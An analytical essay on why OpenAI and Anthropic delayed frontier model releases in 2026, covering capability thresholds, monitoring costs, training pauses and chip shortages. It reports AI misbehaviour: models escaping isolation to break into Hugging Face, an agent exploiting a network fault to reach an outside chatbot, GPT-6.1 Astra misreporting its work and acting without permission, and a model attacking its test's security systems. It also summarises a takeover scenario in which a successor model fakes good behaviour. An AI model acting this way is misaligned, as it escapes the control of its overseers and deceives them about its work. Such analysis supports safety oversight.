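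GPT-6 Astra's delay had two causes. In July, during a hacking test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks while it secured its research systems. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety policy. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it has no plans to release the model.

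Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the delay as possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public on similar grounds in April, so OpenAI's delay was new in that it slowed development as well as release.

By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities at first. The model began to reach customers two days later. The 27 days between the first warning and the launch are only a rough guide to the delay, since OpenAI hasn't published its original planned launch date. The two-week pause may also have started before the warning. The largest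 training run that OpenAI held back, which it restarted on 28 August, was for future versions of Astra, so that pause delayed those versions rather than this launch.

One of those later models was GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled on 28 September. The launch had been days or weeks away, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

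OpenAI chose to work on the safety of later models instead of repairing GPT-6.1 Astra for release. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 17 to 47 days after the planned launch, depending on which day in October OpenAI had intended. OpenAI was still launching other models, and had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

### Where stricter requirements add time

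OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The company has an interest in presenting its delays as caution, but the dated pauses support the statement.

The document divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and release to customers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains how a model moves between them. OpenAI trains the model in an environment with no internet connection. The model must pass tests of its behaviour and of how easily people can monitor it before staff can use it for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. It goes through more safety tests before release, including outside tests for the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews any alerts the model set off during internal use.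 A safety review of the model and its safeguards comes before each new stage, and OpenAI may stop training or drop a release if the evidence is too weak.

Extra checks before staff can use a model lengthen the time from the end of pretraining to release, but not the time from first internal use to release. An outsider who counted only from internal use would miss the delay. The 42 days for Mythos Preview are counted from first internal use, so they leave out Anthropic's earlier 24-hour check.

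Monitoring also makes training itself slower or more expensive. In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it was checking, and said the amount varies a lot between tasks. If a reinforcement-learning run spends 30 days generating answers and the monitoring shares the same chips, that part of the run takes 36 days (30 × 1.2). OpenAI could avoid the extra six days by adding chips.

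Interruptions to training may also have added to the delays. On 20 September, an AI agent in training found a fault in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but 日本時事新聞 reports that staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. Including the two-week pause in the summer, some of OpenAI's most important training was stopped for about 25 days. A model in post-training during both pauses could have lost all 25 days, though no source identifies which models were.

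OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that labs should also have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. Writing these during an earlier run might add no delay. But if a run has to stop until reviewers accept the documents, the wait comes after pretraining and counts towards the interval.

### Waiting to release and waiting to build the next model

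One American proposal would add a wait before release. According to Lawfare, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The effect on launch dates depends on which version of the model the government gets. OpenAI probably had the final version of GPT-5.5 for at most about 21 days before launch. If officials had needed that version for the full 30 days, the launch would have been at least nine days later. If they had accepted an earlier checkpoint, the launch might not have been delayed.

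In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei suggests that a lab with a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This wait is separate from the delay before release, since the lab could release the model to customers on the first day. The rule would slow the arrival of new generations of models without necessarily lengthening the time between training and release. It might even shorten that time, because a lab that can't yet use its best model for research has one less reason to keep it private.

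Anthropic did the opposite with Mythos Preview, which its staff could use widely while the public couldn't use it at all.

### Are longer waits safer?

Delaying a release is easiest to justify when the concern is hacking, because software owners can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may give defenders an advantage before offensive abilities become widespread. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair flaws first.

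The benefit lasts only until attackers can get similar help elsewhere. OpenAI began releasing Astra 149 days after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview. OpenAI considers Astra able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, but it restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities, so the release didn't automatically give them to attackers. Still, a lab acting alone probably can't make the benefit last much longer than its rivals take to catch up.

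A delay also gives the lab time to build safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models faced very hard hacking tasks and had a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI gives no scores for Astra from before the delay, and much of the improvement may have come from training methods the lab had already planned to use.

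*Beware delaying public deployment* argues against such delays. Its main concern is that an AI system could take control against people's wishes, or on behalf of a small group. In its scenario, a lab first uses a model internally to automate its research, and the model builds a more capable successor. If the first model has bad goals, it can pass them on. By the time the lab tests the successor for public release, the successor may be able to fake good behaviour or outmanoeuvre the people who want to stop it. A check before release would then come too late, much as METR argued in 2025.

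The author argues that delaying release can make this worse because it widens the gap between what insiders and everyone else can use. Governments and the public see the latest abilities later and have less time to respond. Outside safety researchers have weaker models to study and work with, and a few companies hold abilities that nobody else has. The author thinks giving a model to selected partners doesn't solve this, since it misses most of the benefits of public use. The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the lab also slows development and internal use.

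Several objections have some force, and the author at least partly accepts most of them. Holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term. Public release also helps rivals, who can use the model for their own research or train on its answers, and the author thinks this may be the biggest drawback of releasing early. Internal use can reveal faults before the public encounters them, as it did with Mythos Preview, although the author would prefer that labs first try models on work less sensitive than AI research. Delaying release may also help win support for slowing development.

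Of the four cases, the criticism applies best to Mythos Preview, which the author thinks Anthropic should have released soon after training, and to GPT-5.6, where the government's request restricted customers and there is no report that it restricted OpenAI's staff. It applies much less to GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI stopped some training and tightened its rules on internal use at the same time. How well it applies to GPT-6.1 Astra depends on whether employees kept using the model after OpenAI dropped the launch, and OpenAI hasn't said whether they did.

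### Could a shortage of chips explain the delays?

A lab without enough chips to serve a model to everyone has a reason to limit its release, and safety is a more flattering explanation than a chip shortage. OpenAI ran short of chips in September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month.

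This could help explain why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra but kept launching other models. OpenAI could offer most of the benefit with the much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, without running another expensive model. But the timing makes a shortage less likely to be the main cause. OpenAI had closed Pro to new subscribers by 11 September, yet later that month it still planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It dropped the plan after the alignment tests. Jain also named two specific faults, and an excuse would probably have been less detailed.

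A chip shortage explains the summer's events even less well. Pausing training frees chips for customers, but OpenAI used some of its computing power for the new monitoring and kept parts of its research idle while engineers rebuilt the systems. OpenAI says this work caused great cost and delay.

The word "largely" means the stated reason for Mythos Preview's limited release may not be the only one. Anthropic may also have been short of chips, since serving a small group of partners takes far fewer than serving the public, or the model may have been too expensive for most customers. Anthropic doesn't discuss either possibility in its system card. But it restricted partners to cybersecurity work, which fits the stated reason better. If it had only been short of chips, it could have limited how much partners used the model and let them choose the tasks.

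### What was a choice and what was a technical limit?

A launch needs several things to be ready, and the slowest one sets the date:

earliest launch = latest of (product ready, safeguards ready, permission given)

Suppose a lab finishes a product 60 days after pretraining and its safeguards after 90, and needs no permission to release it. If the lab doubles the speed of its work on the product, it finishes the product on day 30 but still launches on day 90. Faster post-training brings the release forward only while the product is the last requirement to be met. The last requirement was probably permission for GPT-5.6 and safeguards for GPT-6 Astra.

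When safeguards are ready depends partly on technical work and partly on the company's decisions. Engineers needed time to isolate OpenAI's research systems, but a policy that OpenAI wrote required the work. An internal group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

OpenAI faced a firmer technical limit with GPT-6.1 Astra. It could train the model to be more persistent, but it hadn't managed to keep the model honest and within its permissions to the same degree. With more weeks of testing, OpenAI could have measured that failure better but not fixed it. The company could still have chosen to launch the model with these faults, as it launched GPT-4 in 2023 while admitting that GPT-4 was flawed.

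That doesn't prove that OpenAI has become more cautious since GPT-4. GPT-4 mostly answered questions, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra could work for long periods with access to other people's systems, so the same unreliability could do much more harm. A lab that accepted the same risk in 2026 as in 2023 would still have to demand better behaviour from its models.

The longer delays are compatible with faster technical work and may partly result from it. OpenAI's strictest requirements apply once a model reaches a certain level of ability, and a lab that improves its models faster reaches that level sooner.
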